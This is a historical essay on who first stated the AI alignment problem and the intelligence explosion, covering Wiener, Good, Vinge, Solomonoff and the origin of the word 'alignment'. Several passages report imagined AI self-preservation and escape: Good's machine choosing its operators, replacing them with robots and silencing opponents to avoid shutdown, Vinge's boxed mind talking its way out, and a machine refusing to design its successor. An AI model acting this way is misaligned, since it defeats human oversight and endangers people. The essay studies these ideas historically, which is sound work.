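Samuel allowed one possible exception, for neural networks. Nobody would know the internal connections of such a network, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and could be dangerous. He was not worried, because the largest networks anyone could then build were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. But he wrote that if practical machines of this type arrived, people would have to examine their implications much more closely than he or Wiener had. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so Samuel's reassurance does not cover them.

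Samuel continued to reject Wiener's view. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an earlier Wiener paper of the same title, praised it as level-headed, in contrast to Wiener's 1960 paper. He feared that recent developments in computing would have made Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation" even worse.

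### Wiener and modern alignment compared

Researchers now divide the alignment problem into parts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes specification failures, in which people give a system the wrong goal, from generalization failures, in which the goal is right but the system learns a different one. Gabriel adds the normative question of which values people ought to put into AI systems.

| Feature of modern alignment | Wiener's 1960 paper | His other writings, 1949–1964 |
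|---|---|---|
| A misstated goal | Present | Present |
| A goal the machine learns for itself | Partial | Partial |
| Whose values count | Absent | Partial |
| A research programme | Absent | Absent |

Wiener's examples of the war game, the bottle factory and the monkey's paw all involve a misstated goal. He attributed such misstatements to people communicating their purpose incompletely. He did not explain why a small omission should lead to disaster rather than a slightly worse result.

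Russell gave a reason in his 2014 comment. If a system's objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a bottle factory's controller will run the furnace as hot as it can if more heat yields one more bottle, because its objective doesn't penalise heat. Wiener's examples fit this reasoning, but he offered them as cautionary tales and did not derive them from how optimisation works.

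The second feature is harder to judge. Wiener's checkers program learns new weights, and he wrote that its designer might not understand the "real tactical intentions" behind its operations. The program could, for example, learn to give weight to control of the centre of the board although nobody had programmed it to. But learning changes only the weights, not the definition of winning, so the program still plays to win.

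In a generalization failure, a system learns the wrong final goal even though its trainers specified the right goal and rewarded the right behaviour. For example, a robot trained to fetch parcels in a warehouse where they are always on a red shelf may learn to go to red shelves instead. During training this looks exactly like fetching parcels, so the trainers find out only when someone moves the parcels. Nothing in Wiener's paper resembles this, since all his disasters start with a bad instruction or a bad score. He came closer in 1950, when he remarked that a learning machine need not decide as people would, but he did not say how its aims would come to differ from theirs.

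Wiener offered little in his 1960 paper on whose values count. He wrote of what "we" desire, as though people agreed. Gabriel asks who has the right to choose an AI system's principles when people hold conflicting values, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) includes conflict among the people a system serves in its definition of the alignment problem. It draws on economists' work on delegation, in which an employer hires someone who knows more about the job and may want different things.

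"What we really desire" is ambiguous even for one person. Gabriel distinguishes a machine that does what someone intends from one that does what is good for them. A smoker may really desire a cigarette, and Wiener's sentence leaves open whether the machine should fetch it.

Wiener also did not propose a research programme. He wrote that people's understanding of their machines should develop in step with the machines' performance, and he ended by asking people to use their full imagination to foresee where new techniques might lead. This is sensible advice, but a researcher could not learn from it what to try first. Russell, by contrast, suggested a method that people can test, whether or not it works, in a later contribution to Edge, a website where scientists debate big questions. In this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes how someone behaves and infers what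 goal would explain that behaviour, so nobody has to write the goal down.

### Machines, or the people who own them

In an essay for *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of responses to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the psychologist Steven Pinker emphasised Wiener's fear that the powerful would use machines to control everyone else. On this reading, Wiener worried mainly about what people would do with machines, and machines with the wrong goals were a side issue.

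In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener discussed a review of his work by Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, who had imagined a machine that would govern whole countries. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He thought the real danger was that some group of people would use it to increase their power over the rest. He also worried about work, and predicted "an abrupt and final cessation" of the demand for purely repetitive factory labour.

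These concerns dated from the war. Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener and his colleagues developed cybernetics while designing an anti-aircraft gun, and that he soon began to write and lecture about the field's social and ethical consequences.

Pinker's reading fits the 1960 paper less well, since Wiener did not mention tyrants there and wrote mostly about machines whose makers cannot follow what they are doing. His emphasis may have changed because he had seen Samuel's program learn. In 1950 he had considered an earlier machine too crude to threaten anyone, but by 1960 Samuel's program could beat its programmer. Wiener did not give up his earlier concern, but readers who know only his sentence about purpose will get a narrow idea of what troubled him.

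### One sentence, six descriptions

Writers who quote almost the same words from Wiener describe what he did in very different ways. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, give him the most credit for the idea itself, saying that he "already described" the value alignment problem. They define this problem as matching the values a machine uses to choose its goals with human values, which are complex and hard to state explicitly. Wiener's paper doesn't discuss machines that choose their own goals from values, or how complex human values are.

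Two years later, Gabriel introduced the sentence with "Norbert Wiener wrote that". He was using it to show that desires, intentions and values are different things, so he had no need to call anyone a forerunner. A year later, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) used the same shortened quotation in the opening paragraph of *The Challenge of Value Alignment* and wrote that Wiener "articulated a version of this challenge".

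*Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a survey, quotes Wiener in a section on the field's origins and says that he "has initiated such a concern". *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law paper, makes a more restrained claim about him and also cites Samuel's refutation in a note.

| Source | What Wiener did | How much of the sentence it quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Berberich and Diepold, 2018 | "already described" the problem | All of it, and the two sentences before it |
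| Gabriel, 2020 | "wrote that" | Cuts the reason why people cannot interfere |
| Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021 | "articulated a version of this challenge" | The same cut |
| Shen and colleagues, 2023 | "has initiated such a concern" | All of it |
| *Governing AI Agents*, 2025 | "made the following observation" | All of it |
| *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, 2026 | "warned"; the concern goes back "at least" to him | Drops the condition |

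These verbs credit Wiener with different things. "Wrote" means only that the words are his. "Described" means that his idea was the same as the modern one. "Initiated" means that he was first and suggests that the concern spread from him, although Shen and colleagues themselves say that essentially no research on alignment followed for decades. They report that the number of papers then rose from fewer than 20 a year to more than 400 by about 2017. The 2026 wording allows that someone may have come before him.

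Berberich and Diepold's strong claim is the oldest of the six, so the credit given to Wiener did not grow steadily over time. It did grow between Gabriel's two texts, although the quotation stayed the same. Both versions have "interfere effectively" where *Science* printed "efficiently interfere", so the second probably came from the first or from a shared source. The quotation served a different purpose in each text. In 2020 it was one of three formulations that Gabriel wanted to compare, and in 2021 it opened a chapter, where citing a distinguished forerunner is useful.

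Quoting Wiener in full does not seem to make writers more cautious. Berberich and Diepold, and also Shen and colleagues, include the whole condition and still credit him with the general problem. A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, quotes the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice and points out a "strong overlap" with the forum's own discussions of AI risk, a claim that is easier to defend.

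### Where the word came from

Wiener did not call any of this alignment. The word was already common in other fields. Mechanics align wheels, managers try to align employees' incentives with a company's interests, and researchers in machine translation align a text with its translation. The management sense is closest to the AI sense, because it also concerns acting on another's behalf.

Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter carried that sense over to machines in a little-noticed 2002 paper, *User-agent value alignment*. They started from the economists' problem of delegating to someone whose values differ from one's own, then considered the case in which the agent is a machine that can perceive and do only a few things. They looked for conditions under which a user could trust such an agent, and proved that a designer can always create them.

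The present use dates from late 2014. That November, Edge published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that fears of AI were a new form of religious thinking. In one of the responses, Russell wrote that researchers should aim for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values" and referred to "the value alignment problem".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Muehlhauser's Singularity Institute, adopted the word at about the same time. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, recalled in the LessWrong thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. MIRI shortened "value alignment" to "alignment" because its staff did not want people to think that teaching human values to a machine was the whole problem. Bensinger also found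 that drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November, although earlier drafts had already described systems as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers".

Later in the thread, however, a commenter who had asked Russell in person reported that Russell said he did not coin the name of the problem. The two accounts are compatible if Russell passed on a phrase he had picked up elsewhere, possibly from Shapiro and Shachter. Both accounts are second-hand. The dated drafts are better evidence, but they show only when MIRI changed its wording, not who proposed the change.

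The later spread of the word "alignment" is easier to trace, and a contributor called davidad did so in another LessWrong thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Yudkowsky adopted the word in 2015, and the researcher Paul Christiano was using it by 2016, though he still preferred "AI control" for part of the problem. An alignment newsletter and the Alignment Forum, a website for researchers, began in 2018. Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020. By July 2025, a commenter on Language Log, a linguistics blog, was crediting the word to Yudkowsky or someone in his circle, without mentioning Russell.

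### Wiener on Merton's scale

Wiener earns the top grade, prediscovery, for the problem of the misstated goal. His war machine and his bottle factory both follow their instructions and defeat the purpose behind them. He also concluded that people must get the purpose right before they start a machine that they cannot correct in time. Restating these passages in modern vocabulary would require adding very little.

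The idea is older than Wiener, as Russell acknowledged, but Wiener explained which facts about learning programs made the old stories relevant.

For alignment as a whole, Wiener's grade is anticipation. People who solved every problem in his paper would know exactly what they wanted and state it perfectly, but they could still train a machine on that goal and get one that pursued something else. His 1949 and 1950 remarks about learning machines that defy their makers do not raise the grade, because he never explained how such a machine would acquire its own aims.

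## Who first described an intelligence explosion?

In 1935, a pulp magazine printed a story containing the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good published the idea in 1959, but he usually gets credit for it because of one paragraph in a later paper, dated 1965.

The idea of an intelligence explosion has four parts: machines design machines, each machine is better than the one that designed it, the process speeds up, and people fall behind. The first part requires machines to design other machines, not just make them, which they were doing long before anyone built a computer. Butler mentions such machines in *Erewhon*, but a lathe that cuts parts for a better lathe does not design it. The process must also speed up, because if every redesign adds the same amount and takes a year, machines improve forever at a steady pace and there is no explosion.

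### Campbell's two stories

John W. Campbell (1910–1971), an American writer who later edited the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, published the story "The Last Evolution" in 1932. In it, thinking machines support an idle human race. When invaders attack with a weapon that kills living things, the machines create a new kind of mind, made of pure force, which defeats the invaders and outlasts both the people and the machines. The story is about successors, but its final step is a single jump to something new rather than an accelerating process.

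"The Machine" (1935), which Campbell published under the pen name Don A. Stuart, comes much closer. People on another planet build machines that can think and set one the problem of making a better thinking machine. Its progress is slow at first but speeds up as it improves itself, until it becomes the Machine of the title, which later travels to Earth and looks after everyone there.

That history contains all four parts of the idea, including a reason for the process to speed up, since a better machine is better at improving machines. But Campbell covers it in a few sentences. The rest of the story is about people who have forgotten how to look after themselves because the Machine does it for them, and that plot would work just as well if human engineers had designed the Machine.

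Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists "The Last Evolution" only as further reading under Butler and leaves out "The Machine". It starts the history of the intelligence explosion with von Neumann.

### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could make something at least as complicated as itself. Living things do this, and some of their descendants are more complicated than they are. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that in a chain of machines making machines, each would be simpler than the one before.

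His solution was an automaton that carries a coded description of itself. One component builds whatever the description specifies. Another copies the description and puts the copy into the new automaton, which can then reproduce in the same way. Any change to the description passes to every later generation, and some changes may be improvements.

Von Neumann concluded that there was a threshold of complexity. In a 1948 lecture quoted in the timeline, he said that complication at low levels was "probably degenerative", but that above a certain minimum automata could reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". In five lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he called this minimum a "critical size". Above it, synthesis "if properly arranged, can become explosive", because each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself".

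"Critical size" is a term from nuclear physics, and von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb. In a small lump of uranium, most neutrons escape before splitting another atom, and the chain reaction dies out. In a large enough lump, each generation of neutrons is bigger than the last. These two cases correspond to a *k* below 1 and a *k* above 1 in the sum of gains from repeated redesign. Turing used the same comparison in 1950 for ideas in a mind.

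Muehlhauser writes that von Neumann "came very close to articulating the idea of intelligence explosion". Von Neumann came close to half of it, since he saw that a chain of improvements could either die out or run away, which many later writers leave out. But his automata need not be intelligent. A bacterium is above his threshold, and its descendants can become more complex by accident, without designing anything. He also says nothing in these passages about what would happen to people. His reported remark about a "singularity" does concern human affairs, but it survives only in someone else's words.

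The 1948 lecture appeared in print in 1951. The Illinois lectures did not appear until 1966, in a book that Arthur Burks edited from a transcript after von Neumann's death. The word "explosive" was therefore not yet in print when Good wrote of an "explosion" in 1959. Others had similar ideas by then. In 1952 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a machine that could assemble copies of itself from parts around it and, because it could learn, make other machines better adapted to their surroundings.

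### Good's earlier texts

Good's famous 1965 paragraph contains three references, all to his own earlier work: a 1951 book review, a 1959 report and a 1962 essay.

Good was reviewing a book on calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree. He wrote that a machine might become "a modern oracle", and that it would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior once it could do its own programming. The review therefore describes a threshold and a machine that works on its own instructions, but it doesn't say that the machine would do so repeatedly or that anything would speed up. When Good cited the review in the 1960s as an earlier statement of the explosion, he was reading his later idea into an older text, as historians have since done with texts by other people.

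Good, who then worked for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service, lectured at an IBM laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958, and the following June IBM issued a report based on the lecture. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is mostly about the brain and the perceptron, a machine made of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to recognise shapes.

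Good described the explosion in a single paragraph on the last page. Once people had a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, they could use it to design an even better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur." Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

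Good therefore described the explosion, the risk of extinction and the need for a suitable goal together in June 1959, six months before Wiener's Chicago lecture on automation and six years before the paper for which Good is known. He said much less about the goal than Wiener, who explained how a machine could serve people's stated purpose and still ruin them. Good only asked for the right aim, and seems to have assumed that giving it to the machine would be easy.

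His next paragraph is less well known and more original. He suspected that no artificial brain would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so there would be only a very short period between having no very good machine and having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He therefore argued that researchers should also keep working on intelligent programs for ordinary computers, because those would become useful earlier and would lengthen the transition, giving people "a chance to adapt". The earlier texts contain no similar argument about which line of research would make the arrival of powerful machines more gradual.

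The same report defines learning in a way that partly explains how one improvement could lead to more. According to Good, an organisation learns if experience leads it to change its procedure for reaching an aim in a way that tends to improve the procedure. Its method of making these changes is also a procedure that it can improve, "and so on". Good did not connect this idea with his discussion of the intelligence explosion eight pages later.

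He also thought a really useful artificial brain would probably be built within the next hundred years. If it was, he guessed it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between about 1972 and 1989.

### From a lizard to Newton

In 1962 Good published *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he edited with two colleagues. In it he tried to show how people would build a machine that could design a better one. He reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so the hard part should be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, and one with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost a small percentage more than that. People could then educate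 the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

He wrote, "At this stage there would unquestionably be an explosive development in science," and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than science had ever moved. He expected medicine and other fields to advance enormously from one month to the next, and thought that human scientists might be left in a supporting role. He guessed that this explosive development would come in 1978.

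Good also considered two ways the process could fail. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The more serious possibility was that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In a note, he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can. He thought a ceiling was unlikely, but said that if there was one, specially bred human geniuses might have to break through it.

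A bracketed note at the end, signed "A. Ed." and presumably written by an editor of the book, is less confident in tone. The editor suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The example given, psychical research, now seems a poor one, but the objection is still reasonable, because designing better minds might be one of those problems. In 2012 Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea of runaway self-improvement before 1993. This note, published with Good's essay, is an example of such criticism.

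Muehlhauser also credits Jones and Cade, both writing in 1966, with the idea that rival superintelligent machines would lead to a single authority over the Earth. Good had described this four years earlier, in the same essay. He wrote that if the first two machines were American and Russian, they would presumably decide to join together into one, and that this was "a possible route to world government". He hoped the United Nations would control the result. Cade later argued more fully why governments would hand over power, and his tone was much darker.

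### The paragraph everyone quotes

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Good wanted someone to build the machine soon, but people who cite the paper as a warning seldom mention this sentence.

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, which would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

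Given the definition, the argument is sound up to "even better machines", because a machine that outdoes every engineer can design something that no engineer could. But an explosion doesn't "unquestionably" follow. The definition guarantees that the next machine will be better, but not how much better, or how long the machine after that will take to design. If the gains shrink fast enough, the process stalls, even though each new machine is better than the last.

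Elsewhere in the paper, Good gives some reason to think that the gains would be large. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because people can already make human brains by having children. Good answered that if such a machine were possible, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. He also expected electronic parts to run about a million times as fast as neurons. These points suggest that machine intelligence would not naturally stop at the human level, but they don't rule out a limit a little above it.

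Good was less certain that the machine would benefit people. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or make humanity redundant.

In Good's account, the explosion happens whether or not the machine is docile. Docility decides only whether people can stop inventing things and leave the rest to the machine. The condition of docility is also slightly circular, because the machine is supposed to explain how to control it, but people can rely on the explanation only if the machine is already on their side.

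Good thought it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and said that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He then mentioned a story, without naming it or its author, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. So Good did not claim to be the first person to think of machines designing their successors.

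### One paper with two years

Good (1965) and Good (1966) are the same paper, which appeared in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*, a book series surveying the field. Library catalogues and bibliographies give different years for the volume, and writers copy whichever one they find.

Neither year shows when Good had the idea. According to a note on the paper's first page, he based it on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The timing matters a little for priority, because Minsky published a similar thought in 1966, writing that once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". Good's draft predates Minsky's publication by three years, and the IBM report predates it by seven, although both men's work can be cited as 1966.

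### What quotations leave out

Many people who quote the paragraph stop before the condition. A Gizmodo article, which calls the passage "a simple and elegant proof", stops after "the last invention that man need ever make" and replaces the rest with an ellipsis. The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the quotation at the same place with a full stop, so the reader has no sign that anything is missing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes the condition, in a passage that Bookmate reproduces.

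Three examples are too few to show how common the cut is, but leaving out the last clause clearly changes Good's meaning. It makes him seem to promise that the machine will solve everything, when he wrote that this depends on a problem nobody had solved.

All three quotations also omit, without an ellipsis, a parenthesis after "left far behind" that cites Good's texts of 1951, 1959 and 1962. Leaving out references is normal when quoting and isn't meant to mislead. But these references were the only part of the paragraph that showed the idea was not new in 1965, so the usual way of quoting Good helps the wrong date persist.

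### Switching off the power

Good returned to the dangers in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Most of the article surveys past and future computers, which he sorted into thirteen generations, five of which were still to come. He also proposed "press-button peace", a scheme for international cooperation by computer.

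Good noted that some people thought an ultraintelligent machine could be stopped from taking over if people were ready to switch off its power supply. In the passage that Muehlhauser's timeline quotes, he explained why this might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who were not worried about losing their jobs, and recommend that they be paid well. Later it could replace them with robots, so that no one was left to reach the switch. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the "motivation" of such machines, as they should with politicians.

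In the early steps of Good's scenario, the machine needs neither force nor speed, because it gives advice that sounds reasonable and people take it. Wiener had worried that a machine would finish its work before anyone understood what it was doing, but Good's machine could take years while everyone watched. Good also asked whether a more intelligent machine would let people turn off its power, a question Turing didn't raise when he mentioned turning off the power in 1951.

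Of the early figures in this history, Good came closest to stating the control problem. He did not explain why the machine would try to stay on; Omohundro did that later. But Good had already moved from limiting what a machine can do to shaping its goals, and Bostrom divides his control methods into the same two groups.

In the article, Good also called for an association to study the dangers, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. He argued that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon was enough reason to start, because the effects would be so large. His proposal was more specific than Wiener's request that readers use their imagination.

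In the same article, Good considered what would happen if machines that were not conscious replaced humanity. They might carry on a complex society, he wrote, with nobody there to be interested in it. He gave this "zombie" world a value of zero. He thought that many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery for the sake of a few, had been worth less than zero, and so were worse than the zombie world.

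In 1982 Good asked how to make a machine ethical. Philosophers had failed to settle the main problems of ethics in 2,500 years, and he asked whether people had to solve them before they could design such a machine. He said only that another approach, building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it, "cannot be ruled out". This has the same weakness as his condition about docility, because people would be relying on the machine's answer before they had any assurance that it would try to answer correctly. Late in life he reportedly became much more pessimistic, though the evidence is second-hand.

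### Vinge and Solomonoff

Vinge published a short essay in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was writing partly as a novelist. If such minds were coming, he could not write a believable story set a century ahead.

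Vinge's essay contains very little of Good's argument. Vinge thought that people were about to speed up the evolution of intelligence, and said it did not matter whether they used silicon or DNA. He did not describe machines designing better machines. He was writing about the limit of prediction, and slow change can also lead to a future that is impossible to predict.

Vinge supplied the mechanism ten years later in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a NASA symposium. He quoted Good's paragraph, including its condition, but objected that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would not be a tool for people any more than people are tools for rabbits. Vinge also argued that nobody could keep such a machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do.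 Within a few years of their own time, they could surely offer some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their release. This resembles Good's machine that chooses its own operators, but Vinge makes the difference in speed explicit.

Good had written that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines, but he gave little detail on how it would proceed. Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American mathematician who helped found the theory of how machines can learn from data, described a mechanism in a 1985 paper on the time scale of artificial intelligence. He treated AI systems as additional members of the research community. In his account, more researchers make computing progress faster, which makes each artificial researcher cheaper, so the same budget buys more of them.

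A simplified version of the mathematics shows what this feedback does. Let *x* stand for the ability of the machines. If human researchers alone improve them by a fixed percentage each year, then

d*x*/d*t* = *cx*,

and ability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If the machines do the research, the percentage itself rises with *x*, and

d*x*/d*t* = *cx*².

Each doubling now takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes four years, the next take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the total never exceeds eight years. Mathematically, ability becomes infinite at the end of the eighth year. Solomonoff called this the infinity point. He did not believe anything would really become infinite, and said such a result usually means the equations have stopped being valid.

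Good's "explosion" becomes a definite claim in this form, and whether it is true depends on the second equation. If improvements get harder to find as machines get better, the exponent on *x* can fall to 1 or below, in which case there is no infinity point.

### Who gets the credit now

Most recent accounts credit Good with the first description, in 1965. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with his proposal that machines would one day "be smart enough to make themselves smarter", and says that later authors called this the singularity. That conflates two ideas that Vinge's 1983 essay distinguishes. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* also starts with Good's paragraph, but it treats the size of the returns on each round of improvement as an open problem, which Good had not done.

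Bostrom is more careful, writing that Good "might have been the first to enunciate the essential aspects of this scenario". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list both Good's 1959 report and Solomonoff's paper among earlier discussions, so researchers have had access to the earlier date for more than a decade.

Vinge recently received a surprising credit from a critic, the Princeton mathematician Klainerman. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Klainerman discusses the 2023 public statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and writes that the "true origin of that extinction warning" is Vinge's essay of 1983.

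In the lines Klainerman quotes from the essay, Vinge writes that the world will "pass far beyond our understanding". He does not mention extinction, and people can survive in a world they don't understand. Good had already written of the extermination of the human race in 1959, and Čapek had put it on stage well before that. Klainerman also presents recursive self-improvement as Vinge's proposed mechanism, but a page or so later he says that Vinge adopted the argument from Good's 1965 paper. By his own account, then, the mechanism is eighteen years older than its "true origin". He also repeats Good's line about the last invention, again without the condition.

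Klainerman's objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is better than his history of it. He points out that some present systems already improve parts of their own machinery, as when AlphaEvolve proposed changes to algorithms used in training the language model it runs on. But he argues that improving components under human direction is very different from a process that sustains itself. He compares this to the attempt to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but no one has got them to sustain one another. He thinks anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain how a system that optimises within a given framework would keep producing new frameworks, ever faster.

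Von Neumann worked on a closely related question in the 1940s, when he asked what a machine needs before its descendants can improve rather than degenerate. He had an answer for machines that build other machines, and Good assumed that there was a similar answer for intelligence.

### Grading the candidates

The table sets out which parts of the idea each text contains. "Partly" means that the text suggests the point without stating it.

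| Text | Machines design machines | Each better than the last | The process speeds up | People fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, "The Last Evolution", 1932 | Yes | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |
| Campbell, "The Machine", 1935 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Von Neumann, 1948 | They build, not design | Partly | No | No |
| Von Neumann, 1949 | They build, not design | Yes | Partly | No |
| Turing, about 1951 | No | No | Partly | Yes |
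| Good, 1951 | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Good, 1959 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good, 1965 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vinge, 1983 | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with equations | Yes |
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Campbell's "The Machine" is the earliest text here with all four parts, so Good was not the first to describe an intelligence explosion. On Merton's scale, the story is an anticipation. Campbell used the explosion to explain where his Machine came from, but the consequences he described came from people's dependence on it. An older story may well turn up, since pulp magazines printed many stories about robots and few historians have read them all.

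Good's 1959 report earns the top grade, prediscovery. He predicted that the loop of redesign would actually happen, estimated its cost and rough date, and drew the consequences that people still argue about. His reason for expecting the loop to run away was little more than a guess about critical size. A strict reader could therefore reserve the top grade for Solomonoff, who at least wrote down what would have to be true. But the same reader would have to mark down most modern accounts too, because they rest on Good's paragraph and add little to it.

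Von Neumann's 1949 lecture also anticipates the intelligence explosion, but differently from Campbell. It describes a threshold between a process dying out and running away, which Campbell lacks, but it includes no intelligent designer or human beings. Von Neumann's 1948 lecture and Good's 1951 review only hint at the idea. Turing's talk also only hints at it, because he expected machines to outstrip people quickly by talking to one another and never dying, without any redesign.

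Vinge's 1983 essay also sketches an intelligence explosion, but Good had already described one. Vinge added the argument that the arrival of greater intelligence limits what anyone can foresee, and he called that limit the "singularity".

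## Sayings known only from others' reports

Stanislaw Ulam (1909–1984), a Polish-born mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote of a singularity in human history before Vinge did, in a tribute to his friend von Neumann published in 1958. Many writers have since attributed the word to von Neumann himself, and some have turned it into a warning about AI. Several of Minsky's and Good's best-known remarks also reached readers through other people's reports.

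### One conversation with von Neumann

Von Neumann died in February 1957. On 30 December that year, Ulam sent a draft of an article about him for the American Mathematical Society to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor. Ulam had written the draft in haste to meet a deadline. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he would not change a word.

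Ulam (1957) recalled, on the eighth page of the draft, a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these made it appear that humanity was approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

That one sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam gave no date, and he had known von Neumann for about 25 years, so he could have been remembering something from the year before or from the 1930s. He also did not write that von Neumann used the word "singularity". He put quotation marks around a remark of von Neumann's in the previous sentence and around a joke further down the page, but he used none for the conversation, so he probably did not mean to report anyone's exact words.

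The singularity metaphor may well be Ulam's. Mathematicians often extend a function beyond the range where they first defined it, which they call analytic continuation or prolongation, and a singularity is a point where this fails. Near an essential singularity, the worst kind, the function takes almost every possible value over and over instead of simply growing towards infinity, so its earlier behaviour is no guide to what comes next. A few lines after the famous sentence, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history had shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic prolongation". That metaphor is clearly Ulam's own, and it comes from the same branch of mathematics. But von Neumann liked to talk this way too, so either man could have thought of the singularity metaphor.

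The conversation was about technology in general. Ulam did not mention thinking machines when describing it, although he discussed von Neumann's work on automata elsewhere in the article. He placed the sentence right after von Neumann's worry that civilization might stop valuing abstract science because people's interests could change completely, so he may have meant the conversation as an example of such a change. The two men could also have been talking about war, since Ulam recalled that after 1945 von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

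Von Neumann's own 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, makes the recollection more credible. He wrote that the accelerating industrial revolution had run into an absolute limit. Until then, new technology had always had more territory and larger political units to expand into, which had served as a safety factor. That safety factor had run out, though technical progress could continue. So he did believe that accelerating technology was bringing on a crisis, but he attributed it to powerful inventions on a planet of fixed size, not to machines more intelligent than people.

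Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He introduced it as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann and added that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Both statements go a little further than Ulam did. In a caveat that few people repeat, Vinge said he thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity.

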